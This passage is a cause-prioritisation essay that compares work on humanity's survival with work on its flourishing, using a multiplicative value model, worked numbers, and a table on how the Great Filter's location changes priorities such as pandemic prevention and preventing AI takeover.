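People who want a good future can also try to improve what happens if humanity survives. Forethought approximates the value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the chance of flourishing if humanity survives, so raising either chance matters more when the other is high. If survival is 80% likely and flourishing 10% likely, raising the chance of flourishing by one percentage point adds 0.8 points to the chance of a great future, while raising the chance of survival by one point adds only 0.1.

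The less likely factor is therefore more important, but it may also be harder to move on the logistic curve. If *S* is the chance of survival and *F* the chance of flourishing, work on flourishing is worth *S*/*F* times as much as work on survival when both add the same number of percentage points, and (1 − *F*)/(1 − *S*) times as much when both add the same amount to the log-odds.

| Chance of survival | Chance of flourishing | Relative value of flourishing work, equal gains in points | Relative value, equal gains in log-odds |
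|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Forethought's penalties for uncertainty would roughly halve the 4.5 in the first row, but flourishing would keep its lead. If the chance of survival falls to 1%, flourishing loses that lead, and work on either factor adds much less value than in the first row. These comparisons assume that a unit of work moves both factors equally far in log-odds, which nobody has measured.

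Forethought also recommends planning as if the other factor will go well. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. If humanity survives, its chance of flourishing is 60% in the hopeful world and 2% in the bleak one. One project raises the chance of survival by one percentage point in the hopeful world only, and another raises it by three points in the bleak world only. The second project adds three times as much to the chance of survival, but the first adds ten times as much to the chance of a great future. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive today should still choose the second.

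Survival work also has less room to help when survival is already likely. If the chance of survival is 80%, even perfect protection would make the future only 1.25 times as valuable on average, whereas if flourishing now has a 10% chance, guaranteeing it could make the future ten times as valuable. If the chance of survival is 1%, perfect protection could multiply the future's average value by 100. Flourishing work could still do more good if it could make a surviving future hundreds of times better, but an argument from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that pessimists could do such work well.

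Work on flourishing is useful only if humanity survives, so a pessimist has to plan for worlds they don't expect. For someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everybody, those might be worlds where a small group seized power with the help of AI, where attacks on data centres stopped its development, or where civilisation collapsed and lost most of its knowledge. It is hard to predict what any of these worlds would be like from today's trends. Survival might even change the pessimist's moral views. If we survived because nobody could build machines as intelligent as humans, that might suggest humans are special in other ways too, and that animals matter less than the pessimist had thought.

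The worlds where humanity survives also differ, so a reform that helps in one can do harm in another. Giving governments more power over AI companies might be good if humanity survived because governments were unexpectedly wise, but bad if it survived because they blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI. Whatever upheaval saved humanity might also undo the reform.

This objection is strong for a pessimist who thinks only a drastic change could save us, but much weaker if survival depends on one piece of luck. For example, a feared invention might turn out to be impossible, leaving a world much like ours. Or if the filter is a deadly technology that most civilisations happen to discover, a civilisation lucky enough to miss it could have ordinary politics, and efforts to improve its future could have lasting effects.

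### What depends on the filter's location

| Priority | If the filter is early | If the filter is late |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Judge by the ordinary risk | The same |
| Preventing pandemics | Judge by the ordinary risk | More important, especially against poorly understood threats |
| Preventing AI takeover | Keeps its full importance | Less important if another disaster usually comes first |
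| Studying the dangers of new technology | Useful | Much more important |
| Avoiding a permanent ban on expansion | A smaller concern | A major concern for people who want expansion |
| Cheap and obvious plans | Judge on their merits | Discount their chance of success |
| Improving a surviving future | More important, if survival is likely | Less important, if survival is unlikely |

The last row depends on the chance of survival. A late filter lowers that chance only if civilisations die out, rather than remain around their own stars. If most survive safely without expanding, improving the lives of their members could be the best use of effort.

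The filter's location matters least for work that people can already justify by the risks they know about. Pandemic monitoring is worth funding if the filter is early, and if it is late, the same monitoring might detect a pathogen that nobody had predicted. A late filter weakens the case for work on preventing AI takeover, because it is a reason to think that something else will stop us first. But someone who gives an early filter even odds should cut their estimate of the AI risk by at most half for this reason, and a 10% risk that falls to 5% is still among the largest on the list.
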